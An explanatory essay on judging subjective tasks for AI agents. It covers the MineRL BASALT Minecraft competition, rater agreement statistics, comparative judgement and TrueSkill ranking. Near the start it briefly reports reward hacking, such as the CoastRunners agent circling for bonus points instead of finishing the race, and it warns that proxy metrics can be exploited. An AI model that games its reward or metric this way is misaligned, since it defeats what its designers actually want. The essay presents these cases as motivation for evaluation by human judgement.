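# Judging subjective goals for AI agents: beauty, style matching and agreement between raters

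## Goals with no correct answer, and how agreement about them is measured

A subjective goal is a task whose success depends on what people think of the result, such as writing a moving poem or designing a pleasant garden. These tasks have no answer key, and sensible people can disagree about the same garden. Researchers now set such goals for AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and act in it over many steps. The researchers must then combine the opinions of raters (the people who judge an agent's work) into a verdict and work out how much to trust it.

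The MineRL BASALT competition, which ran in 2021 and 2022, provides two simple examples. It was set in Minecraft, a video game in which players choose their own goals and dig up and stack blocks in a landscape of hills, forests and villages. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the instructions that entrants saw.

For the waterfall task, the agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water, some cobblestone, a pickaxe and a shovel. It has five minutes to "build a beautiful waterfall" and then move to a spot from which to "take a scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent presses the Escape key, which ends the attempt, and whatever fills the screen at that moment counts as the picture. (In 2021 the agent threw a snowball instead.)

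For the house task, the agent starts in or near a village and has twelve minutes to build "a new house in the style of the village". The house has to stand in an appropriate place, such as beside the village path. The organisers were "more interested in having slight deviations" within the same style and did not want an exact copy of an existing house. The agent may level the ground to make room, but it must not harm the village by doing things such as taking animals from pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers. At the end, it turns around slowly to show the walls and roof.

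The agent has a real choice of style because it carries far more than it needs. MineRL, the project behind the software, lists thirty kinds of item in the starting inventory, including sandstone, terracotta, snow, packed ice and four kinds of log. A desert village and a village in a cold forest use different materials, so the agent has to pick the ones that match the village.

The two remaining tasks were to find a cave and to pen a pair of animals next to a village house. Entrants trained a separate agent for each task. The agents saw only the game's picture and acted through keyboard and mouse.

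### Why the organisers provided no score

Programmers usually give a game-playing agent its goal by writing a reward function, a rule that scores how well the agent is doing. During training, the agent tries many actions and shifts towards those that score higher. This works when the rule matches what the programmer wants, but it can fail badly if the match is slightly off.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, recall an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, and it learned to circle forever collecting power-ups for bonus points instead of finishing the race. They also note that in Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, an agent can earn about a third of an expert's reward when its training signal is a constant that carries no information about the task,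 because merely surviving earns points. They attribute these failures to training that treats the reward function as the whole truth about what the designer wants in every possible situation, when it is only evidence of that, and possibly flawed.

BASALT's organisers therefore looked for tasks that people can describe in a sentence but nobody can easily score in code. Rohin Shah, who led the organising team, explained in his newsletter that if a program could grade the waterfalls, entrants could train their agents on it, and the task would have a reward function. For this reason, people had to do the grading.

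A reader objected that a program could grade parts of the job, such as finding water, and leave only the beauty of the waterfall to humans. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft. The organisers had considered tasks that they could grade using the game's internal data, which entrants were not allowed to use, but had not thought of any they liked as much. The objection seems right to me, at least for these tasks, since each mixes things a program could check with things it could not.

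Code can build a house even where no program can judge whether the house is good. The rules let entrants write a reward function or a script if they thought it would help, as long as they took no hidden data from the game. The 2022 winners, a team called GoUp, built their houses with fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors, as Milani and colleagues describe.

Minecraft suited the purpose because an agent can infer little about its goal from the environment. In many Atari games, an agent that does anything other than play as intended soon dies or gets stuck, so the goal is clear from the game. In Minecraft, an agent on a mountainside can't tell from its surroundings that its goal involves a waterfall.

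The wider hope was that AI systems would learn what people want from people's own judgements. Shah and colleagues suggested that lawmakers, who cannot define "fair" or "safe" in code, might instead require companies to train systems on a reasonable person's understanding of those words. Most of the difficulty in judging subjective goals comes from two points they conceded in a footnote, that people may disagree about such things and that their methods could only match some particular person's view.

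### Four judgements in one

To answer "Which agent did better?" for a waterfall or a house, a rater has to weigh up to four things.

Completion is the closest to a matter of fact, since it depends on whether water falls and whether the agent made it fall. Even this takes some care to judge. The organisers' 2021 example agent had learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but it seldom made one. A rater who saw only its last frame might have given it credit for a natural waterfall.

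Beauty applies to both the waterfall and the picture of it, and an agent can also complete the task without a beautiful result. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the 2022 raters' answers in *BEDD*, including answers to separate questions about each attempt. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, but it did worse than they did on choice of location and picture quality.

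Fit with the surroundings matters most for the house. A handsome sandstone villa would fail in a village of spruce cabins, where an ugly cabin might pass. Fit is harder to judge because the organisers preferred slight deviations to a perfect copy.

Respect for limits differs from the other components because an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. In the *BEDD* paper, Milani and colleagues advise researchers to check their raters' answers against an agent that acts at random, which should score poorly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. Judging this component also takes interpretation, because levelling ground for a new house is allowed and digging up a farm is not, though both remove blocks from a village.

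Suppose a programmer tries to capture one of the four, beauty, with a formula that scores the share of the final picture that shows water. A well-framed waterfall among hills might score 15%, while an agent standing right up against the water scores 100%. If the programmer adds a rule that the agent must stand twenty blocks away, the best strategy becomes finding the broadest bare slope, where one bucket of water spreads into a sheet, and photographing that. Each further rule will block one trick, but nothing in the formula refers to beauty.

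Real measurements have the same weakness. In the recordings that accompany *BEDD*, human players clicked the right mouse button about 180 times while building a house and between 20 and 40 times while making a waterfall. Since that button places blocks, Milani and colleagues treat the count as a useful sign of whether an agent is building anything. But an agent could click 180 times without building a house, and they warn against training an agent to raise the count because such measures "can be easily exploited".

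### Reliability and validity

When people do the grading, a researcher has to check whether their answers are reliable and valid. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same work give the same result. Validity is how far a judgement measures the quality the researcher wants to measure. If two raters judging the beauty of waterfalls both pick the taller one in each pair, they will agree almost every time, and their answers will be highly reliable. The answers are valid only if height is what makes a waterfall beautiful.

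BASALT's organisers considered both the reliability and the validity of their raters' judgements. Shah and colleagues wrote that a second round of judging would not return exactly the same numbers, but should return similar ones. They worried less about validity. Raters might give too much weight to features that hardly matter, but entrants in a contest only have to satisfy the raters they get. That is a fair position for a competition. Outside a contest, they added, someone would have to make sure that the raters' judgements track real-world value, which is a harder problem.

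The 2021 BASALT ranking came from thousands of comparisons between pairs of videos, and the top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) thought it plausible that another round of judging would change the order of those three, although they were well ahead of the other teams.

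Low reliability can come from the objects being judged as well as from the raters. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, distinguish agreement, which is how close the judgements are to each other, from reliability in a stricter sense, which is how well the judgements tell the objects apart. The same amount of error lowers reliability more when the objects are nearly alike. In BASALT's 2021 results, scores ranged from −0.76 to 2.81 on the waterfall task but only from −0.12 to 0.18 on the house task, because no team had made much progress on it. Reliability measured on those houses would have been poor, but it would have been wrong to conclude that people cannot judge houses.

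High reliability is not evidence of validity. People who look at photographs of strangers largely agree on who seems trustworthy or competent, but Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) point out in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that there is limited evidence that these impressions are accurate. An impression of trustworthiness could at least in principle be checked by finding out whether the person keeps promises, but it is much less clear what a judgement of beauty could be checked against.

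### Measuring agreement between two raters

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Suppose raters A and B each look at the same 100 pairs of waterfalls and say whether the left or right one is better.

| | B chooses left | B chooses right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses left | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A chooses right | 15 | 25 | 40 |
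| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so their agreement is 0.70, but they would often agree even without looking at the waterfalls. Each rater chooses left 60% of the time. If both chose at random with those odds, they would both choose left in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both choose right in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.52.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

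κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Vanbelle and colleagues find it more intuitive to think about disagreement. A and B disagree on 30% of pairs, compared with the 48% expected by chance. That is 37.5% less disagreement, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.375.

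Krippendorff's alpha uses nearly the same idea. It pools all 200 answers, 120 for left and 80 for right. The chance that two answers drawn from the pool without replacement would differ is 2 × 120 × 80 / (200 × 199), or about 0.482. The observed disagreement is 0.30, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.482, or about 0.378. With this many answers, alpha barely differs from kappa. It is more useful when many raters have each judged only some of the work, as in BASALT's 2022 evaluation, which had 65 paid workers and 3,049 usable answers.

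A score of 0.375 is "fair" on a widely used scale, where that label covers 0.21 to 0.40. But the medical paper *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses the scale, acknowledges that the scale's categories are arbitrary. The uncertainty is also larger than people tend to expect. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.56, or from "slight" to "moderate" on the same scale.

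Kappa also depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If the raters still agree on 70 of 100 pairs, but both choose left on all 70, and the 30 disagreements are split evenly as before, each rater chooses left 85% of the time. Chance agreement then rises to 0.745, and kappa drops to −0.18. Vanbelle and colleagues note that kappa can be near zero even when raters agree on 85% of cases. For comparisons, shuffling which video appears on the left partly fixes this by keeping either answer from dominating. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no question such as whether the agent made a waterfall, because if hardly any agent did, the answers will be lopsided however careful the raters are.

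Frequent draws also raise the agreement expected by chance. BASALT's raters could call a pair equal, and in 2021 they did so 80% of the time, according to Milani and colleagues. Two raters who each gave 80% draws, and divided the rest evenly between left and right, would agree by chance on 66% of pairs. On the 2022 waterfall task, about 31% of ratings were draws, and the same calculation gives 33%. An observed agreement of 70% would therefore mean a kappa of about 0.12 with 80% draws and 0.55 with 31%.

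With more than two raters, the usual approach is to average agreement over every pair. Fleiss' kappa does this by counting, for each item, the proportion of rater pairs that gave the same answer (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). One unusual rater can then lower the whole figure. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 30% and 45% abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Average agreement across all pairs is 0.73, with a kappa of about 0.45. Without the fifth doctor, the figures are 0.88 and about 0.75. The coefficient cannot show whether the fifth doctor is careless or has spotted something the others missed.

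### Why an average can be stable while individuals disagree

A group's average score can be reliable even when its members agree little with one another. Suppose people score waterfalls from 1 to 10, and the reliability of a single rater is 0.3. Roughly speaking, 30% of the variation in one person's scores reflects differences between waterfalls that raters in general respond to. The other 70% comes from that person's own taste and from noise, such as a lapse of attention. Averaging ten people's scores leaves the shared part of the variance at 0.30, while the individual parts largely cancel, and their variance falls to a tenth of what it was, 0.07. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or about 0.81.

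This is the Spearman–Brown formula, in which ρ is the reliability of one rater and n is the number of raters:

reliability of the mean = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81

Averaging the scores of five raters would give a reliability of 0.68, and averaging fifty would give 0.96, even though the individual raters agree with each other no more than before. If the scores follow a bell curve, two individual raters with a reliability of 0.3 will agree on which of two waterfalls is better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average scores of two separate panels of ten will agree about 80% of the time.

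A high figure for the average is therefore easy to misread. Psychologists who study faces usually report Cronbach's alpha, which differs from Krippendorff's alpha and describes the average of the whole group. Kramer and colleagues object that it rises as researchers add raters, even when agreement between them stays the same. They cite work on attractiveness in which Cronbach's alpha reached 0.95 although shared taste (common to most people) and private taste (stable within one person but particular to them) contributed equally to the ratings. Neither the formula nor Cronbach's alpha separates private taste from noise. Researchers have to ask the same people to rate the same things twice to do that.

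A stable average doesn't require raters to be looking for the same thing, either. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that when a test's questions are drawn at random from a large pool, its reliability approaches 1 as the test grows, whether the questions measure one ability or several. The same reasoning applies when raters take the place of questions. If 60% of people like tall, narrow waterfalls and 40% like broad ones, a large panel will favour the tall ones every time, even though 40% of people disagree with that choice.

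The formula also assumes that the extra raters resemble the first ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* illustrates this with ratings of children's aggressiveness. A researcher who uses two trained students as raters can train more, but this isn't possible when the raters are a child's parents. The opinions of ten casual Minecraft players predict those of another ten casual players, but may be a poor guide to what architects would think.

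### Four ways of judging, and where they part

Evaluators disagree about how to handle these difficulties. Some think raters are poor at giving absolute scores but much better at saying which of two attempts they prefer, so they would collect comparisons and compute a ranking, as BASALT did. Others think a preference alone hides too much, and would have raters score location, materials, style and harm separately. Some favor expert juries, since a panel that knows buildings may notice what a crowd overlooks. Critics of averaging want the spread of opinion reported alongside the result, or in place of it, because a single number cannot show that four people in ten disagreed.

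The disagreement is partly factual, because how much an average loses depends on how much taste people share. It loses little if they share most of it, but a great deal if half of taste is private. Style matching may be easier to judge than beauty because raters can compare the work with the village, though it may only seem easier. It is also uncertain whether raters who agree are responding to the right thing, and whether an AI model trained to predict their answers could replace them.

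## The case for comparing two attempts and ranking the results

A rater scoring a waterfall out of 10 must first decide what a 7 looks like. One person may save 9 and 10 for the best waterfall they can imagine, another may start at 10 and take off a point for each fault, and either may become stricter over an afternoon. A rater who sees two waterfalls side by side only has to say which is better, and can do that without a scale or a definition of beauty.

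Education researchers call this method comparative judgement and use it for work that is hard to mark, such as essays and designs. One argument for it, found in *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement*, is that assessors who only choose the better piece cannot differ in severity. A strict examiner and a lenient one may give the same essay a 5 and an 8, yet both prefer it to another essay. Comparing does not correct for any differences in their taste.

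Comparing also lets organisers use judgements that raters can't put into words. Someone may see that water dropping off a cliff into a lake looks better than water spreading down a bank, but not know what rule they applied. Shah and colleagues noticed that comparing also let them keep the 2021 contest's rules loose, because any method that got the task done counted as progress. Entrants asked hardly any questions about the rules. The organisers reused the set-up for a second prize by asking raters which agent behaved more like a human.

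Comparing attempts also makes it easier to judge unfinished work. Milani and colleagues ask how to score an agent that completes only part of a task. A house with two walls and no roof has no obvious score out of 10, but most people would rank it above an empty plot and below a finished cabin.

### Speed and agreement in a small experiment

A comparison carries less information than a score, because it leaves out how much better the winner was. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, estimated how much this matters, using 477 paintings that five people had each rated from 0 to 10. For pairs of paintings, they kept only which one had the higher rating, and trained a neural network on these comparisons. With ten comparisons per painting, the network predicted ratings of representational paintings (mostly landscapes) nearly as well as a network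 trained on the ratings themselves, within 5 to 10%. It did less well on abstract paintings. So the order alone preserves much of what the ratings contain, at least for representational paintings. But because the comparisons were derived from ratings, the study doesn't show whether people judge better when they compare.

Bethi and colleagues ran a small experiment with seven people and dropped the two who gave the same answer throughout. Each of the remaining five rated ten paintings from 1 to 10 for beauty and for liking, and then made ten comparisons. The table shows the average times and how often two participants preferred the same painting. The agreement figures are averages over the ten possible pairs of participants, calculated from the paper's tables.

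| Paintings and question | Seconds per rating | Seconds per comparison | Agreement, from ratings | Agreement, from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, beauty | 25.3 | 13.9 | 69% | 60% |
| Abstract, liking | 25.3 | 13.9 | 68% | 60% |
| Representational, beauty | 29.2 | 7.5 | 85% | 44% |
| Representational, liking | 29.2 | 7.5 | 69% | 44% |

Comparing took about 60% less time overall than rating, 10.7 seconds against 27.3. However, everyone did the ratings first, so they had already had practice before the comparisons, and may also have been tired and keen to finish.

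In Bethi and colleagues' study, participants agreed with each other less when they compared than when they scored, in all four conditions. When comparing representational paintings, they agreed less often than if they had chosen at random. These results are awkward for the method, because the paper cites the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 "law of comparative judgment" for the idea that people are more consistent when they compare.

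I would not read much into this. Two participants shared only five comparisons in each condition, so one changed answer moves their agreement by 20 percentage points. The conversion from ratings to preferences also left out pairs that a participant had rated equally. Those are the closest calls, so leaving them out makes the ratings look more consistent. The experiment gives modest evidence that comparing is faster and no evidence that it makes people agree more.

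The time saving may not carry over to agents either. A painting takes a second to look at, so raters presumably spent most of the 27 seconds choosing a number. In 2022, BASALT's raters took about five minutes per comparison, with two videos to watch. Scoring an attempt requires watching only one, so comparing long recordings could easily take more time per answer than scoring them.

### How BASALT ran its comparisons

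The organisers recorded every agent in the same fixed set of Minecraft worlds. For each comparison, they showed a rater the task description and two videos that started from the same spot in the same world, so neither agent had the advantage of better terrain. The rater chose the left player, the right player or a draw. In 2022, the rater also had to answer separate questions about each attempt and justify the overall choice in at least 100 characters.

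Software chose each pair to reduce the uncertainty in the ranking as much as possible. Comparing a human expert with an agent that presses keys at random is nearly a waste of money, since the winner is obvious. It is more useful to compare two agents with similar scores, or to include a new agent that has had few comparisons. The 2022 rules, on the host platform AIcrowd's contest page, *NeurIPS 2022*, provided for two rounds of comparisons. Up to 50 teams would enter the first, and the top 20 would advance to a longer round that ran until their order settled.

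The raters in 2021 were a small group of hired contractors. In 2022 the organisers switched to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of 99%. They also had to score 65% on a quiz about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. The quiz tested knowledge of the game rather than the ability to judge how buildings or landscapes look.

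The written justifications were the most useful filter. The organisers read them and threw out 417 answers with duplicated or irrelevant text, about 12% of the total, leaving 3,049 usable ones. Participation was uneven. Around ten of the 65 workers gave more than 100 answers each, and together supplied at least a third of the data. Milani and colleagues consider this a healthy spread because even the busiest worker gave only a tenth of the answers. I agree that no single person could decide the result, but those ten people's tastes could still influence it heavily.

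The data cost $14,849, or a little under $5 per valid answer. The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it. Workers needed only about a third of that time, so they earned roughly $44 an hour. The total comes to about $870 for each of the 17 competitors in the published data. Shah and colleagues' proposal for 2021 had budgeted around $100 per submission.

### Turning comparisons into scores

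Counting wins is not enough to rank the agents, because they face different opponents. An agent that wins six out of ten against strong rivals may be better than one that wins eight out of ten against weak ones. According to *Comparative judgement in education research*, the usual solution in education is to collect many either-or decisions from several assessors and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them, which gives each piece of work a single score.

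The Bradley–Terry model assigns every competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Two attempts of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed results most likely. Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best estimate of a − b, the difference in their strengths, is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. If B beats C in 12 of 20, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and b − c is about 0.41. Adding the two gives a − c of about 1.50, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, even if no rater has compared them directly.

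The formula depends only on the difference between two strengths, so adding 100 to every competitor's strength would not change its predictions. It also assumes that all competitors can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. If most raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no three strengths could reproduce the results, and the model would give all three similar strengths. When raters are divided, a single score may also hide their disagreement.

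BASALT used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers designed for online games. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes it from an entrant's point of view. TrueSkill represents each agent's skill as a bell curve, where the mean is the best estimate and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. After every comparison, it updates both agents' curves using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

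To see what one update does, take two new agents, A and B. Both start with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 8.33. TrueSkill also assumes that performance varies from one attempt to the next, with a deviation called beta, here 4.17. Assume for simplicity that raters can't call a draw. The difference between the two performances then has a deviation of

c = √(8.33² + 8.33² + 2 × 4.17²) ≈ 13.2

Before the comparison, the expected difference is 0. Then the rater prefers A, so A's performance must have been the higher one. The average of the upper half of a bell curve lies 0.798 deviations above its centre, and TrueSkill uses this number to work out how far to move the means:

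change in mean = (8.33² / 13.2) × 0.798 ≈ 4.2

A rises to 29.2 and B falls to 20.8. The uncertainty shrinks as well. Each agent's own variance, 8.33², is 40% of c², and the new variance is

8.33² × (1 − 0.40 × 0.798²) ≈ 51.8

so both deviations drop to about 7.2.

After this one comparison, TrueSkill would give A a 76% chance of winning a rematch. Basic Bradley–Terry would rate A infinitely stronger, because A has won every comparison so far and that rating makes the results most likely. TrueSkill avoids this because it starts by assuming that agents are roughly similar.

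A second comparison has a smaller effect if it goes as expected. Another win would add only 1.8 to A's mean, whereas a loss would subtract 5.7. The loss would leave A at about 23.5 and B at 26.5, although each agent had won once. An exact calculation using both results together would rate them equally. TrueSkill simplifies its estimates after every comparison, so the order of the results can matter a little, mostly while an agent has few comparisons.

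TrueSkill treats a draw as a sign that the two performances fell within some margin of each other. It moves the two mean skill estimates closer together and reduces their uncertainty. Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the rating system from chess, because Elo keeps no estimate of uncertainty and handles only two competitors at a time. BASALT never used TrueSkill's ability to handle more than two, since its raters only saw pairs.

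### One ranking from four tasks

The organisers calculated separate TrueSkill scores for the four tasks and then had to combine them. Simply adding the scores up would have given most weight to whichever task spread the agents out furthest. Their 2021 proposal was to put every task on the same scale, by subtracting the average score for the task and dividing by the standard deviation of the agents' scores on it. (This deviation measures how far apart the agents are. It is separate from TrueSkill's uncertainty about each one.)

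The trouble comes when all the agents do about equally badly. Their scores on the 2021 house task had a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so dividing by it would have made every gap eleven times as large. TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single agent was typically around 0.7, far more than the gap between the best house-builder and the worst. The organisers would have been magnifying noise. They therefore refused to divide by anything smaller than 1:

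normalised score = (score − mean) / max(deviation, 1)

This floor made a large difference to the result. The next table gives the official 2021 averages for the top four teams and two recalculations from the published scores, one that leaves out the waterfall task and one that keeps all four tasks but removes the floor.

| Team | Official average | Without the waterfall task | Without the floor |
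|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

KAIROS won the competition because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, where no other team scored above 0.21. It was slightly below average at finding caves and building houses, and it drops to fourth without the waterfall task. Under the formula in the original proposal, which had no floor, KAIROS also comes fourth and obsidian wins comfortably.

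I think the organisers were right to add the floor, because without it a few lucky comparisons between bad houses could have decided the prize. But all three columns use the same raters' answers, so the ranking of the top teams also depended on the choice of how much each task should count.

The 2.81 probably reflects finishing the task more than beauty. KAIROS trained its agent to walk up mountains by imitating human players, and people wrote the steps for placing the water and moving back to take the picture. The organisers' example agent, which seldom made a waterfall, learned entirely from recordings, in which pouring the water takes a tiny fraction of the time. An agent that reliably makes a waterfall will beat one that makes none, even if raters don't find the waterfall beautiful.

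### What the 2022 raters chose

In 2022 the organisers added two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, to mark the top and bottom of the range. Both humans were authors of the *BEDD* paper.

| Competitor | Waterfall | House | Average of all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
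| voggite | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The humans finished far ahead of every agent, and the random agent came last on all four tasks. GoUp clearly beat the other agents. Second and third place were 0.07 apart, a difference worth $1,000 in prize money. These agents are now four years old, so their scores don't show what current agents can build.

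The KAIROS team's own test of its 2021 agent gave a different result for waterfalls. The team, Goecks and colleagues, collected 268 comparisons from seven people. Their agent scored 26.5 (±1.4) on the waterfall task and human players scored 24.4 (±1.6), so the agent's lead was about as large as its margin of error. More importantly, the human videos came from the competition's training recordings, and some of those players never completed the task. The two organisers who played in 2022 set a much higher standard. Whether agents beat humans at waterfalls therefore depended a good deal on which humans the raters saw.

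Raters also called fewer draws in 2022, with the rate falling from 80% the year before to 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls, and 44% for both animal pens and houses. Milani and colleagues see the drop as a sign that the evaluation worked well, but note that it might come from the switch to Mechanical Turk. Contractors and Turk workers may differ in how readily they call a draw, and a worker who has to write 100 characters of justification may feel pressure to find a difference.

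The competitors had changed too. All the 2022 entrants could start from a large pretrained model that could already navigate Minecraft, and some comparisons were very easy to judge because they included an expert human or the random agent. The published figures don't separate these causes, so the fall in draws is weak evidence that raters had become better at telling agents apart.

### Near-ties, relative scores and missing checks

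Comparisons are noisiest when two agents are about equally good. Suppose raters prefer one agent to another in 55% of the comparisons that they don't call a draw. The organisers would need about 380 of these decided comparisons to be reasonably sure that the true figure was above 50%. If 80% of answers were draws, they would have to collect about 1,900 answers about this pair. The entire 2022 waterfall task had 682 answers, spread over all the competitors.

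Mistakes about near-ties seem to matter little when the aim is to find a good agent. If two agents are almost equally good, putting the wrong one first does little harm, and the organisers could declare a tie. Such mistakes matter more to a team that loses a prize because of one, or to a researcher who wants to know whether a small change improved an agent.

The scores also have no meaning outside the group that produced them. KAIROS's average of 0.67 in 2021 can't be compared with GoUp's 0.73 in 2022, because GoUp was scored relative to a group with two expert humans at the top and a random agent at the bottom, and KAIROS faced neither. Adding one very weak agent to a contest would lower the average and so raise everyone else's normalised score.

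Organisers can get around much of this by keeping some competitors fixed. Milani and colleagues released the 2022 videos and answers so that researchers could compare a new agent with the same humans, baseline and random agent. Such a score still would not show whether the work is any good, because the winner of a comparison may only be the less bad of two failures. One answer that counted towards a waterfall score had nothing to do with a waterfall. In this justification, which Milani and colleagues picked at random, the rater explained that the left player couldn't get up the mountain, and that the right player hadn't finished the task either but at least seemed to know how to move around.

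The organisers themselves used absolute grades when they needed a quick answer during the 2022 contest. They watched one recording of each submission and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no better than the random agent, 2 matched the baseline and 5 was human level. The grades gave entrants only a rough idea of where they stood and did not affect the final result. But they show that scoring becomes easier once people have examples of what the numbers mean, which weakens the argument for comparing attempts.

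More seriously, none of the BASALT papers report a coefficient of agreement between raters, such as kappa or alpha. They give draw rates, working times and the length of the justifications, but readers can't tell how often two people would have made the same choice. To measure that, the organisers would have had to show the same pair of videos to several raters, and each repeat would have used money that could have paid for a new pair.

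TrueSkill treats every answer as independent evidence about an agent's skill, regardless of who gives it. If one worker who likes tall waterfalls gives 200 answers, TrueSkill counts them as it would count 200 answers from 200 people, so its estimate of the uncertainty is too small.

The 2022 results do give some indirect evidence that raters agreed, though. Both humans beat every agent on all four tasks, and the random agent lost on all four. Raters who answered at random, or whose standards were completely private, would not have produced the same pattern four times, so they must have agreed about large differences in quality. It is unknown how much they agreed about the middle of the ranking, where most of the agents had similar scores.

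### Adaptive pairs and apparent reliability

Choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty saves money, but it can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Education researchers have studied this problem in some depth because very high reliability figures attracted exam boards to adaptive comparative judgement, in which earlier results determine which pieces a judge sees next.

Those figures are usually scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between pieces of work rather than error. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) used simulations to show that adaptive pairing could raise this statistic above 0.8 even when the judgements were random.

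Adaptive pairing can exaggerate differences that arose by luck. Suppose raters judge 16 equally good waterfalls by tossing coins. After a few rounds, some waterfalls have won every time. An adaptive system then pairs the lucky ones with each other and the unlucky ones with each other, because those comparisons look the most informative. The winner between two "strong" waterfalls gets credit for beating a strong opponent, so the scores spread further apart. An adaptive system seldom pairs the top waterfall with the bottom one, although a few such comparisons would show that the gap was luck, because the bottom one would win about half of them.

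The same thing happens with real judges, to a lesser degree. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes an experiment with 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. One set of examiners judged pairs chosen by an adaptive system, and another set judged random pairs. The adaptive pairs gave a reliability of 0.97. The researchers then compared every essay in a smaller group with every other, which showed that the scale had stretched and gave a corrected figure of 0.84. The random pairs gave a reliability of 0.72, but their scores matched other measures of the pupils' work slightly better.

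The number of comparisons needed depends on how reliable the ranking must be. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two pieces, so ranking 20 waterfalls would take 100 to 140 comparisons for the lower level and 260 to 370 for the higher. Judging all 190 possible pairs once would give a reliability between the two.

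*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) analysed 101 datasets from several fields and found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, a somewhat easier rule than the earlier one. It also found that scale separation reliability can serve as a proxy for agreement between raters if researchers require 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. The two recommendations conflict, since ten comparisons would barely have reached 0.70 in the earlier analysis. I would treat ten as a minimum and collect more wherever the decision depends on small differences.

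By this standard, BASALT's 2022 evaluation probably had enough data to rank agents over many attempts, but too little to say which single waterfall was the most beautiful. On the waterfall task, each competitor took part in about 80 comparisons on average. These covered around ten different worlds, so each video had only about eight comparisons, and nearly a third of all the answers were draws.

The organisers didn't report a scale separation reliability, so readers could not have been misled by an inflated one. But the second round was meant to continue until the order settled, and an order can settle partly because the system has stopped selecting the comparisons that might change it. A simple safeguard would be to set aside a fraction of the comparisons for randomly chosen pairs, leave them out of the scoring, and check how often the scores predict the raters' choices on those pairs. Outsiders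 could understand the resulting figure without knowing anything about TrueSkill.

### Rankings by public vote

Organisers can avoid the cost of paid raters by asking the public to judge instead. BASALT tried this in 2021 with a leaderboard that anyone could contribute to. Entrants had to compare other teams' agents whenever they submitted a new one, and the organisers offered lottery prizes to encourage more people to take part. According to Shah and colleagues, the leaderboard never had enough comparisons for a reliable ranking, and its order was completely different from the final one. They advised future organisers to make the public leaderboard accurate or remove it. The leaderboard seems to have failed mainly because it had too few comparisons, but its voters were also a different group from the contractors, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

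Websites that rank AI models have since attracted far more people. Adi Singh, a school student, started one of them, MC-Bench, which again uses Minecraft. AI models receive the same short prompt, such as one for a beach hut or a snowman, and write code that places the blocks. Visitors compare two builds, vote for the one they prefer, and only then learn which models made them. Other sites, such as Design Arena and WebDev Arena, collect similar votes on websites and other designs made by models.

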